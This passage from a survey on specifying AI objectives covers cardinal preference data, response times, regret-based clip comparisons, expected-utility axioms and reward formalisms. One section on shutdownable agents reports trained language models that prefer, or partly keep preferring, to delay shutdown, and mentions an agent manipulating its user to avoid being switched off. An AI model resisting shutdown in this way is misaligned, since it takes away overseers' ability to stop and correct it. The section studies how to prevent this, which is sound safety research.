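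The proof covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. People could also compare across prompts, by saying whether they would rather have the medical answer or the spelling corrected. The nurse and the proofreader would answer that question differently, and neither would need to give a number. People could also compare whole chatbots, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that one such judgment might take a labeller weeks. The theorem shows that the usual comparisons omit important information, but numerical answers are only one way to collect it.

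A method that can't always find the best model may still come close. *Distortion* measures how much welfare a method can lose in the worst case because it uses only comparisons. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible distortion guarantee if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Why a spelling fix can look as important as a medical one

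Whitfill and Slocum's proof assumes that people always pick the response they prefer. A defender of ordinary comparisons can reply that real people choose inconsistently, and that the Bradley–Terry model uses this inconsistency to estimate the strength of their preferences.

But people can choose consistently even when they care little, as the parcel robot's owner might about a short delay. Whitfill and Slocum give the counterexample of two responses that differ only by an obvious spelling error. The choice is easy, so nearly everyone will pick the corrected version, just as nearly everyone will pick accurate health information over dangerous misinformation. If 98% do so in both cases, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same reward difference of 3.9, even though the spelling correction is trivial.

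Most datasets also contain each pair of responses only once, so the reward model has to infer the share from similar pairs rather than observe it.

Whitfill and Slocum also make the statistical argument that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of preference strengths, whereas the payments they collected cluster more tightly around the middle and have thinner tails. This argument is weaker, because the model's logistic curve describes repeated choices between the same two responses. The payments come from thousands of different pairs, and the model does not restrict how preference strength varies from pair to pair.

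### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses from two existing collections of chatbot conversations. Labellers ranked the two responses and entered the most they would pay to get the better one. The dataset also includes answers from labellers who instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

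Let $w_i$ be the payment for moving from response $y_i$ to response $y_i'$ on prompt $x_i$. The reward model minimizes the squared error

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2,$$

so that differences in reward match the payments as closely as possible. If someone would pay 100 for the medical correction and 0.2 for the spelling correction, the first counts as much as 500 of the second. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data and payments that measure utility exactly, maximizing the average of this reward always yields the preferred model among those available. They also adapt DPO to payments and call the result CDPO, for "cardinal".

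The labellers said that naming a price added roughly 6–10% to the time per judgment. In an example with a high payment of 6.34, one response explained common data structures and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low payment of 0.13, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was slightly more formal and informative.

On held-out data, a model trained with CDPO predicted the payments with 56% less squared error than one trained with DPO. This suggests that the payments contain more than noise. But the comparison favored CDPO, because its training data included the payments and DPO's included only which response won.

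### Three experiments

In the first experiment, labellers considered two hypothetical chatbots that differed on three prompts. They compared the responses to each prompt and named their prices, then said which chatbot they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum used the answers about single prompts to fit one number, which set the weight of each chatbot in a mixture of the two. CDPO gave more weight to the preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

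In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. The figures total more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeller had no preference between the chatbots. This is the most direct evidence for payments, since the standard was the labellers' own choice between chatbots. However, labellers who had just named three prices could have made that choice by adding them up. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in pilot studies and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

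The second experiment used simulated preferences and real training. An existing reward model scored pairs of responses. CDPO received the exact difference between the two scores, and DPO received only its sign. Both methods fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter language model, and the model trained with CDPO gave responses that earned a 50% higher average reward. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000, and its advantage came mainly from pairs with large differences. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that strength data would be worth collecting even if it cost ten times as much. But the simulated strengths had no errors, and the reward model that supplied them also graded the results, so the experiment shows the value of perfect strength data, which people can't provide.

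The third experiment repeated this training with the human payments:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
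| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO loses accuracy on style and gains some on substance. But guessing would score 50% on the first row, so neither model learned much about which response people prefer. On Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot responses, CDPO won about 55% more often than DPO but still won only 6% of its comparisons.

The results also depend heavily on how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. With a weaker penalty, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With a stronger one, both ranked 34% correctly, well below chance. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at every setting, but this experiment has no error bars, so the size of its advantage is hard to judge. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods performed almost identically.

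### What a payment measures

The proof for payments assumes that utility is *quasi-linear* in money, meaning that each additional dollar is worth the same to a person however much they are already paying. In practice, each additional dollar usually matters more as the payment grows, so someone may offer $60 instead of $100 for an improvement that matters a hundred times as much to them as one they value at $1. Payments would then understate strong preferences, which are the ones they are supposed to identify.

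Comparing payments across people also requires money to be worth the same to each of them. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of the college-advice chatbot, the students who most need to hear about the Pell Grant have the least to spend, so raw payments would undervalue the information. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also any real difference in how much people care. In theory they largely avoid this problem because they aim to satisfy a single developer, but five labellers stood in for that developer, and their answers matched only about 67% of the time on a small shared set of examples.

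The payments in the study were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to support their view that stated and real payments are broadly similar. If people overstated every payment by the same factor, the order of the chatbots would stay the same. Uneven overstatement would do more harm, for example if people exaggerated how much they would pay for medical accuracy because that sounds responsible.

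A payment may also reflect how well someone understands the choice. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) analyses how much compensation a person would need to switch to the option they rejected, an amount economists often treat as strength of preference. In its model, the person's preferences are fixed, and the compensation depends on how well they understand the problem. So a labeller with no medical training might name a low price for correcting a dangerous error because they aren't sure it is an error.

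### Other ways to ask

Rating scales and sliders do not involve money, but they have no natural unit. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a rating of 5 need not represent five times as much improvement as a rating of 1. One solution is to learn the sizes of the steps from the data. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), a person puts levels in order and places cards between neighbouring levels, with more cards for a larger gap. The method assigns each number of cards to a range of strengths and estimates the boundaries between these ranges, so a third card can add more than the first.

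Labels such as "strong" and "weak" are easier still. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) observes that people find it hard to report exact utilities, and that many datasets already include these labels. It treats a preference as strong when the difference in utility exceeds a threshold. It also cites earlier work in which even a little information about strength brought the winner of an election closer to the option with the highest welfare. But if one annotator's threshold is much lower than another's, the same label means different things.

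Designers could also ask people which qualities matter to them in general. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared such stated priorities with people's ratings of AI responses. The match was close to zero when the researchers measured the qualities with text features they designed, but positive when they used other participants' perceptions of the responses. An apparent conflict between what people say they value and what they rate highly may therefore come partly from how researchers measure qualities such as clarity.

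Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery questions, which need neither money nor a scale, for future work. To compare importance across prompts, a lottery has to involve both prompts. For example, a labeller could choose between a guaranteed spelling correction and a small chance of the medical correction. With strengths of 0.2 and 100, the labeller would be indifferent when that chance was 0.2%. Few people could say reliably whether they would be indifferent at 0.2% or 0.4%, although the second would halve the relative importance of the medical error.

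### Reading strength from hesitation

Software can record how long someone takes to choose without asking them anything. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The larger the difference in reward $\Delta$, the faster the evidence builds up. With the threshold set to 1, the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

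$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\Delta}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh \Delta}{\Delta}.$$

Decision times help most when preferences are strong. For reward differences of 3 and 4, people choose the better option 99.75% and 99.97% of the time, so it would take thousands of choices to distinguish them. But the average decision times are 0.33 and 0.25, so the second is about a quarter shorter. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are linear in known features, the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses decision times, grows only polynomially. Their method also beat learning from choices alone in experiments with synthetic and partly synthetic data.

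In real data, decision times also depend on how fast a person reads and how long the text is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within groups such as one annotator's answers. If an annotator decided faster on one pair than on another, the reward model learns to give the first pair a larger difference in reward. The same method works with any other sign of preference strength.

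Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, with four annotations per pair. They scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate test. Response times didn't help, perhaps because the annotators also had to explain their choices, which took extra time. Using labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score by 0.6 points over the Bradley–Terry model, but the gain was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs.

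Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example calls into question whether agreement is a good signal of the strength of a preference. Four annotators will all quickly choose the response without the spelling error, so response times have the same weakness. The success of agreement on RewardBench 2 doesn't refute this objection, because a reward model can get better at picking the better response without learning how much better it is. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring learned strength by the correlation between true and predicted differences in utility. They could calculate this only for simulated annotators, whose true utilities they knew. In those simulations, response times improved the estimates of strength.

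### What a comparison of two behaviours reports

A chatbot response is complete when someone judges it. People who train robots or game-playing agents often compare short clips of a task that continues after each clip ends. A designer has to know what a preference between clips refers to before interpreting its strength. It could refer to what happened in the clip, how good the agent's decisions were, or where the agent ended up.

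Researchers have a formula for each interpretation. For a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, they are

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t),$$

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \text{partial return} + V(s_T).$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Regret is therefore the expected return that the agent lost through its choices. $V(s_T)$ is the viewer's estimate of the return still to come. Each formula can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry model, with the sign reversed for regret because lower regret is better.

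Suppose a parcel robot receives a reward of 20 for a delivery and loses 1 for every minute of driving. Three clips each show one action from the same junction. In the first, the robot waits while traffic builds up, and the best route then takes seven minutes. In the second, it drives along the main road for a minute and has four minutes of driving left. In the third, it takes two minutes to cross a market and comes out one minute from the address. The market is clear only one day in four, and on other days the robot gets stuck and needs another 17 minutes.

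| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the junction | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Takes the main road | −1 | 0 | 15 |
| Crosses the market on a clear day | −2 | 10 | 17 |

The main road is the best decision, with an expected return of 15. Crossing the market has an expected return of $-2 + 0.25 \times 19 + 0.75 \times 3 = 5$, so its regret is 10, even though this crossing went well. Someone who judges by partial return prefers waiting, one who judges by regret prefers the main road, and one who judges by bootstrapped return (with accurate estimates) prefers the market. If a designer assumes the wrong formula, the agent will learn the wrong rewards even from sincere answers.

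### Evidence for regret

Most methods for learning rewards from clips assume that preferences depend on partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret instead in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, one clip ends while a car is speeding toward a brick wall, and in the other the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because the crash hasn't happened yet.

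Knox and colleagues also prove that judgments based on partial return may not contain enough information to find the best policy. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. People who always prefer the clip with the higher partial return rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the agent should gamble only if the prize is above 10. Judgments based on regret reveal whether it should gamble, because with a prize of 11 even a losing gamble was the right decision, and people who judge by regret would prefer it to the safe action. In effect, they compare lotteries instead of outcomes. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies.

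Researchers tested how people compare clips by teaching participants the scoring rules of a delivery game on a grid and asking them to choose between clips. After filtering, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured how well two formulas, partial return and regret, predicted these choices, using cross-entropy, which is 0.69 for a coin toss and 0 for perfect predictions. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. With enough data, rewards learned with either formula led to near-optimal behaviour, but regret needed fewer comparisons. Regret described these people's choices better, though it was still far from predicting all of them.

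### When people are wrong about the world

The regret formula assumes that people recognize the best action when they see it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that we often want AI systems to help with decisions that people can't judge well. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure on the right. A viewer wrongly believes that the robot will reappear on the right if it leaves the grid on the left, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. An agent that knows the real layout and assumes the viewer does too will conclude that something on the left is rewarding.

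With bootstrapped return, the agent learns two functions from the comparisons, the reward $r$ and the viewer's estimates $V$. The mistaken belief about the edge affects $V$, which the agent can discard while keeping $r$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned reward expresses the viewer's goals if some reward can express them and the viewer prefers whichever clip leads to the better imagined future. The proof also requires that a clip's final state has no permanent effect on that imagined future.

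In a simulation with two artificial viewers who wanted the same thing but disagreed about the edges of the grid, the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to recover the reward reasonably accurately on a grid of only 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same square, because the viewer's estimates then cancelled out.

Regret and bootstrapped return often agree. They can rank two clips differently when the clips begin in different places, when chance affects the results of actions, as in the market, or when the viewer's estimates are wrong. Otherwise, they rank the clips identically.

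### Changing the answers to fit the formula

Designers can also try to get people to answer the way the formula assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to do this in the delivery game.

First, they showed each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip, without telling people to use the number. With about 40 people in each group, each display moved answers significantly toward the matching formula. This shows that people can be influenced, but the method isn't practical, because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward.

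Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained people to calculate either partial return or regret, with ten people per group. Both groups' answers moved significantly toward the formula they had learned. When other participants had the same training and then judged clips from a different game, only the training in partial return had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that having to both calculate regret and learn a new game was too tiring. Untrained people's answers were also already closer to regret, which left less room for improvement.

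The easiest intervention was to change the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group of nine people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly toward partial return, while the one about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a third question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to where the agent ended up, but it moved answers significantly toward regret instead.

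Answers that fit a preference formula more closely usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. Training people in partial return made their answers fit that formula much better, yet the rewards learned from those answers performed worse than rewards learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what partial return can reveal.

Participants in these experiments were applying scoring rules they had just learned, so a change in their answers couldn't be a change in their own values. Outside a game, nobody knows the true reward, and a designer who trains annotators might not know whether the training clarified their preferences or replaced them. The choice of formula also matters less for chatbots that people judge one response at a time, because the formulas differ mainly when a task has many steps.

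Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking more than one question about the same behaviour. In the gamble with an unknown prize, questions about outcomes would show that winning is better than safety, which is better than losing. Questions about decisions would show whether the prize is worth more or less than 10.

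## Whether a goal must obey the axioms of expected utility

Bowling and colleagues' theorem about scalar rewards and Whitfill and Slocum's case for measuring preference strength both assume a person whose preferences satisfy the four expected-utility axioms. Real preferences often violate one of them. Defenders of the reward hypothesis usually treat such violations as flaws in the preferences, while critics treat them as flaws in the formalism.

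Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many ways people's choices violate the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour used to pursue it. An owner who wants punctual deliveries may decide badly because they misjudge the odds that a battery will last, but that doesn't make the goal incoherent.

This reply works for mistakes that people would correct if someone pointed them out. It also makes the axioms harder to test, because designers learn about goals mostly by watching people choose. And the theorem assumes that people can express their goals rationally, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

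### Allais's choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised one of the best-known objections to independence. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets, with these prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
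| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person picks. Independence requires people to ignore those tickets, and without them the two choices are identical. In utilities, the safe pick implies

$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(\$0),$$

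and the risky pick implies the opposite.

One defence of these people is that winning nothing feels worse after giving up a certain $1 million. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, but winning nothing after refusing a certain $1 million has a utility of −2. The safe option then has the higher expected utility in the first choice (1 against 0.99), and the risky option has the higher expected utility in the second (0.12 against 0.11). A scalar reward can express both preferences if the state records what the agent turned down.

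However, if people may describe outcomes in as much detail as they like, no pattern of choices can violate the axioms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person may care about the difference, and argues that having passed up something better is not such a difference. A designer who works for a particular owner can be less strict and, if passing up something better would make the owner miserable, count that misery as part of the outcome.

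### A limit on an average

Independence also fails for some goals that involve no disappointment. In a *constrained decision process*, the agent maximizes one expected return while keeping others above set limits. Bowling and colleagues credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing in 2020 that a single reward generally can't express such a goal.

Suppose a town limits the average noise a delivery robot makes. The robot's first reward counts deliveries, and its second reward counts unused noise allowance. The owner wants as many deliveries as possible while the second reward averages at least 0, and ranks every plan that breaks the limit below every plan that respects it. The robot can spend a day on the expressway, $x = (10, -1)$, on side streets, $s = (5, 0)$, or charging at the depot, $c = (0, 1)$.

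| Plan | Average deliveries | Average unused allowance | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| $x$ | 10 | −1 | No |
| Half $s$, half $c$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half $x$, half $c$ | 5 | 0 | Yes |

The owner prefers $s$ to $x$, but prefers an equal mixture of $x$ and $c$ to an equal mixture of $s$ and $c$, because the quiet days at the depot make up for the loud days on the expressway. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

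The reversal depends on applying the limit to an average. If the town fined the robot for every loud day, charging on other days wouldn't help, and the owner would prefer half $s$ and half $c$. But some real limits apply to probabilities or averages, such as a regulator's cap on the chance of an accident.

### Paying for what was free

The main argument for the axioms is that anyone who violates them can be exploited. In the simplest *money pump*, a person with cyclic preferences pays a small fee for each of several trades and ends up with the original item. Gustafsson constructs money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and intends them to work even against people who know all the offers in advance.

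The argument for independence applies to the robot. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the robot spends the day at the depot or on the expressway. Before the toss, a trader offers to leave this arrangement alone for a fee worth one delivery. If the robot refuses and the coin sends it to the expressway, the trader will offer to swap the expressway for the side streets.

The robot can predict that it would accept the swap, because by then it would be choosing between $x$ and $s$, and only $s$ meets the limit. Refusing to pay the fee therefore leads to half $s$ and half $c$, which averages 2.5 deliveries. Paying leads to half $x$ and half $c$ minus the fee, which averages 4 deliveries and just meets the limit. So the robot pays, although it could have averaged 5 by refusing both offers.

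This goal also has no optimal policy in Colaço Carr and colleagues' sense, which requires a policy to remain best after every history. The best plan before the toss includes the expressway, but after the toss the robot would rather take the side streets.

The robot could avoid exploitation by *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that if the robot prefers the side streets when the time comes, taking the expressway anyway is irrational. If the robot instead changes its preference to fit the plan, the original preference still looks irrational, because the robot had to abandon it to avoid being exploited.

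An owner with a limit on averages can reply that the robot has misunderstood the goal. The goal ranks complete policies, and the best one takes the expressway after that result of the toss because the other result would have kept the robot at the depot. Gustafsson's argument assumes that only the options still ahead should affect a choice, but the owner's goal also depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. A defender of the constrained goal has little reason to accept that assumption, though the money pump will convince someone who already does.

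### Risks that no benefit can offset

Adding a detour, $b = (1, 0)$, shows that the same limit violates continuity. The owner ranks $s$ above $b$ and $b$ above $x$, so continuity requires some mixture of $s$ and $x$ to be exactly as good as $b$. If the mixture includes $x$ with probability $q$, its unused allowance averages $-q$, so for any $q > 0$ it breaks the limit and ranks below $b$. At $q = 0$ the mixture is $s$, which ranks above $b$, so no mixture is exactly as good as $b$.

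In 1953 Melvin Hausner extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to preferences that violate continuity. His version assigns each lottery a vector of utilities and ranks lotteries by comparing these vectors in lexicographic order. It can represent the preferences of an owner who puts safety strictly first, but not the noise limit, which also violates independence.

Gustafsson's example of a continuity violation is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, but would accept no risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Such a person would pay as much to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death as to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, so a seller could charge them the full price for removing almost no risk.

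Gustafsson calls this only "almost a money-pump argument", because the buyer does get something for the fee. An owner who understands the cost and still wants absolute priority isn't obviously making a mistake.

### Having no preference

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that people may be unable to compare, such as justice and mercy. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer one if it gets slightly better, but someone who can't compare them may still have no preference.

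Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, illustrates this with ice cream. A person may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent this pattern exactly, because it would have to give pistachio the same utility as both kinds of mint and also give mint with chips a higher utility than plain mint.

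Robert Aumann published a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. In his theory, a utility function can match every preference a person has, but it also ranks options that the person can't compare. Other economists use a set of utility functions and count one option as better only if every function in the set ranks it higher.

A scalar reward has the same limitation as Aumann's single function. It can favour the chocolate chips, but it must also place pistachio above, below or level with each kind of mint. An owner with no view may not mind which flavour the agent picks. But if the reward happens to favour pistachio, the agent will also give something up to get it, and the owner might object.

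Gustafsson replies that completeness requires only that people be disposed to rank any two options when they compare them, not that they have an opinion about every pair in advance. Similarly, a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. This resolves the worry that completeness requires too much of a limited mind, but not the claim that some comparisons have no answer.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

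Thornley wants to create gaps in an agent's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown. An agent that can achieve more in a longer run has a reason to avoid being switched off. If its preferences are complete, it will be neutral between a long run and a short one only when the two are exactly equally good, and any small improvement to the long run will make the agent prefer it.

Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

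Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). In one small grid, an agent has two steps and can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary reward teaches the agent to press the button every time.

Their reward also decreases the more often the agent has already chosen a run of the same length in a series of 32 runs. Because the agent can't observe its earlier choices, it does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as much as it can in the time available.

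The training signal is still one number per step, so a scalar reward over a series of runs can be used to train an agent to lack a preference between single runs, even though no scalar reward for single runs can represent that lack of preference.

Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices between longer and shorter runs. On new choices of the same kind, Qwen's average probability of picking a longer run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Whichever length they chose, both models almost always picked the better option of that length.

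In a harder test, the models could delay shutdown in a way that raised their expected score overall but lowered it for each possible run length. Qwen's average probability of choosing the delay fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's fell from 42% to 23%. In a control test, delaying shutdown also raised the score for each length, so a neutral agent should have chosen to delay. Llama was still reluctant, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown at all.

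In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this neutrality can forfeit much of the available value. In the grid with two coins, the neutral agent averages 3 and an ordinary agent gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would still stop early half the time and average 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would better match the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximized expected coins would prefer the longer run.

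An agent could prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The preference is context-sensitive but can be complete, and a reward can express it if the state records the request. Thornley doubts that training could instil it reliably, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work is not.

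### Can someone exploit the gaps?

Suppose a person has an apple and can't compare it with an orange. A trader offers the orange for the apple, then offers the apple back for the orange plus a small fee. If the person also can't compare the orange with the apple minus the fee, they can accept both trades without going against a preference, but they end up with the same apple and less money.

Gustafsson accepts that a cautious person would refuse the first trade, but constructs a longer series of offers that catches cautious people too. Thornley again answers with resolute choice. For example, an agent could refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent need not act against its preferences to follow this rule, because it can use its memory of what it turned down to decide between options it can't compare. That makes resolute choice easier to defend here than in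 cases where the agent has to override a preference.

Gustafsson would still object that options the agent has turned down are a sunk cost and shouldn't affect its choice. Thornley replies that an agent's designer need only care whether the agent can stick to a plan, even if some philosophers consider doing so irrational.

Thornley's earlier essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) distinguishes the claim that rationality requires an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Gustafsson defends only the first claim, and doesn't assume that anyone is likely to encounter a money pump. How often an agent will meet such offers matters a great deal to a designer.

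### An argument from evolution

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the goals of living things violate two of the axioms, completeness and independence. They don't dispute the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

Hamidi and Deacon argue against completeness on the grounds that evolution produces organisms for different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. But they also say that evolution has no purposes, so the lack of a ranking between species doesn't show that any agent has incomplete preferences.

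Their argument against independence is stronger. An animal has several drives, such as hunger and the need to keep its temperature stable. They concede that one number can combine them, and that the state can record which need is most urgent. But they argue that many drives work as limits to respect rather than quantities to maximize. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget", which has the same structure as the noise limit. The best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, with equal odds, and no scalar reward can make that policy the only optimal one.

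This argument also depends on applying the limit to an average. A lethal temperature kills an animal on the day it occurs, however mild the other days are. A scalar reward can represent this without violating independence by ending the run when the animal dies. To show a violation, Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that animals keep the *probability* of death under a fixed limit instead of trading risk against food.

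### What would settle the question

More exploitation arguments of the same kind are unlikely to settle the dispute about independence and completeness, because they assume that an agent should ignore the options it turned down and the events that didn't happen. For a particular goal, asking its owner would be more useful. A designer could show the owner two conflicting choices and explain why they conflict.

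If the owner then changes one answer, the original pattern was a mistake, and an ordinary reward may be enough. If the owner keeps both answers but mentions something the description left out, such as disappointment, the designer can add it to the state. If the owner keeps both answers and has nothing to add, perhaps because the law limits average noise, the formalism does not fit the goal, and the designer needs an explicit constraint.

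Whether capable agents would keep incomplete preferences is an empirical question. Cullen and colleagues' language models made one decision at a time. A harder test would give a more capable agent a long series of trades designed to exploit the gaps in its preferences, and let it modify those preferences. The agent might stick to a plan, or it might start ranking the options that its designers trained it not to compare.

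## What the choice of formalism means for specifying an objective

When an ordinary reward cannot express an owner's goal, the designer needs another formalism, such as a constraint, a longer memory or several rewards. Choosing one requires knowing what each one cannot express and whether an agent can learn from it. Even when a formalism can express the goal, designers sometimes specify it badly.

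### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, from Markov rewards to a direct ranking of all policies. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy order that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. Their comparison covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that depend only on the current state. It uses a constant discount, so it excludes rewards with a separate discount for each transition, which Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows.

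Five of the formalisms can each express a policy order that none of the other four can:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | By expected return, with rewards that can depend on a limited memory of the past | Make the score jump when the policy changes very slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | By the probability that a formula about the whole history is true | Give a history any grade between true and false |
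| Limit average reward | By the average reward per step over an endless run | Count anything that happens only for a limited time |
| Regularised reward | By expected return, adjusted for how the agent spreads its choices over the available actions | Remember the past |
| Outer nonlinear reward | By some function of the expected return | Separate two policies with the same expected return |

Linear temporal logic can state a goal such as "eventually visit the depot". A robot with even a one-in-a-million chance of turning into the depot at every junction will eventually visit it, while a robot with no chance never will. The probability that the formula is true therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the chance is above zero, and no reward machine can reproduce this jump. But a formula can only be true or false, so where nothing happens by chance, the logic can't express even an ordinal preference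 over three outcomes, such as ranking an on-time delivery above a late one and a late one above none.

A regularised reward can include a bonus for varied behaviour that makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. No Markov reward can do this. An outer nonlinear reward suits an owner who wants at least half of all deliveries to be on time but is indifferent to any improvement beyond that. Scores for single histories can't express this indifference, because if punctual deliveries raise the score, a policy with 70% of them will score higher than one with 60%.

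More expressive formalisms require more work from the designer. One such formalism scores each run by applying an arbitrary function to its return. Subramani and colleagues prove that it can express any objective that can be expressed by scoring every history separately. They do this by choosing rewards so that the return records the whole history. Suppose a robot has eight possible transitions, numbered 1 to 8, and each transition's number is its reward. With a discount of 0.1, the transitions 3, 1, 4 and 1 give a return of 3.141. The digits list the transitions in order, so a function of the return can give each history any score. But writing that function amounts to scoring every history, and two almost identical returns may need opposite scores.

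Another formalism applies a function to the expected returns of many rewards. For its full expressive power, it needs one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 rewards with 100 states and four actions. Even a formalism that can assign any number to any policy cannot express some lexicographic orders. A direct ranking of all policies can express every objective, but the designer must supply that ranking in full.

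Subramani and colleagues suspect that no formalism at the top of their hierarchy is practical to optimize in general. They don't prove this, and they leave the trade-off between expressive power and ease of optimization to later work. They advise learning several formalisms and choosing one for the task.

### The crash risk in published driving rewards

Driving is a good test of whether these limits cause designers' actual problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. It examined ten of the reward functions in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them.

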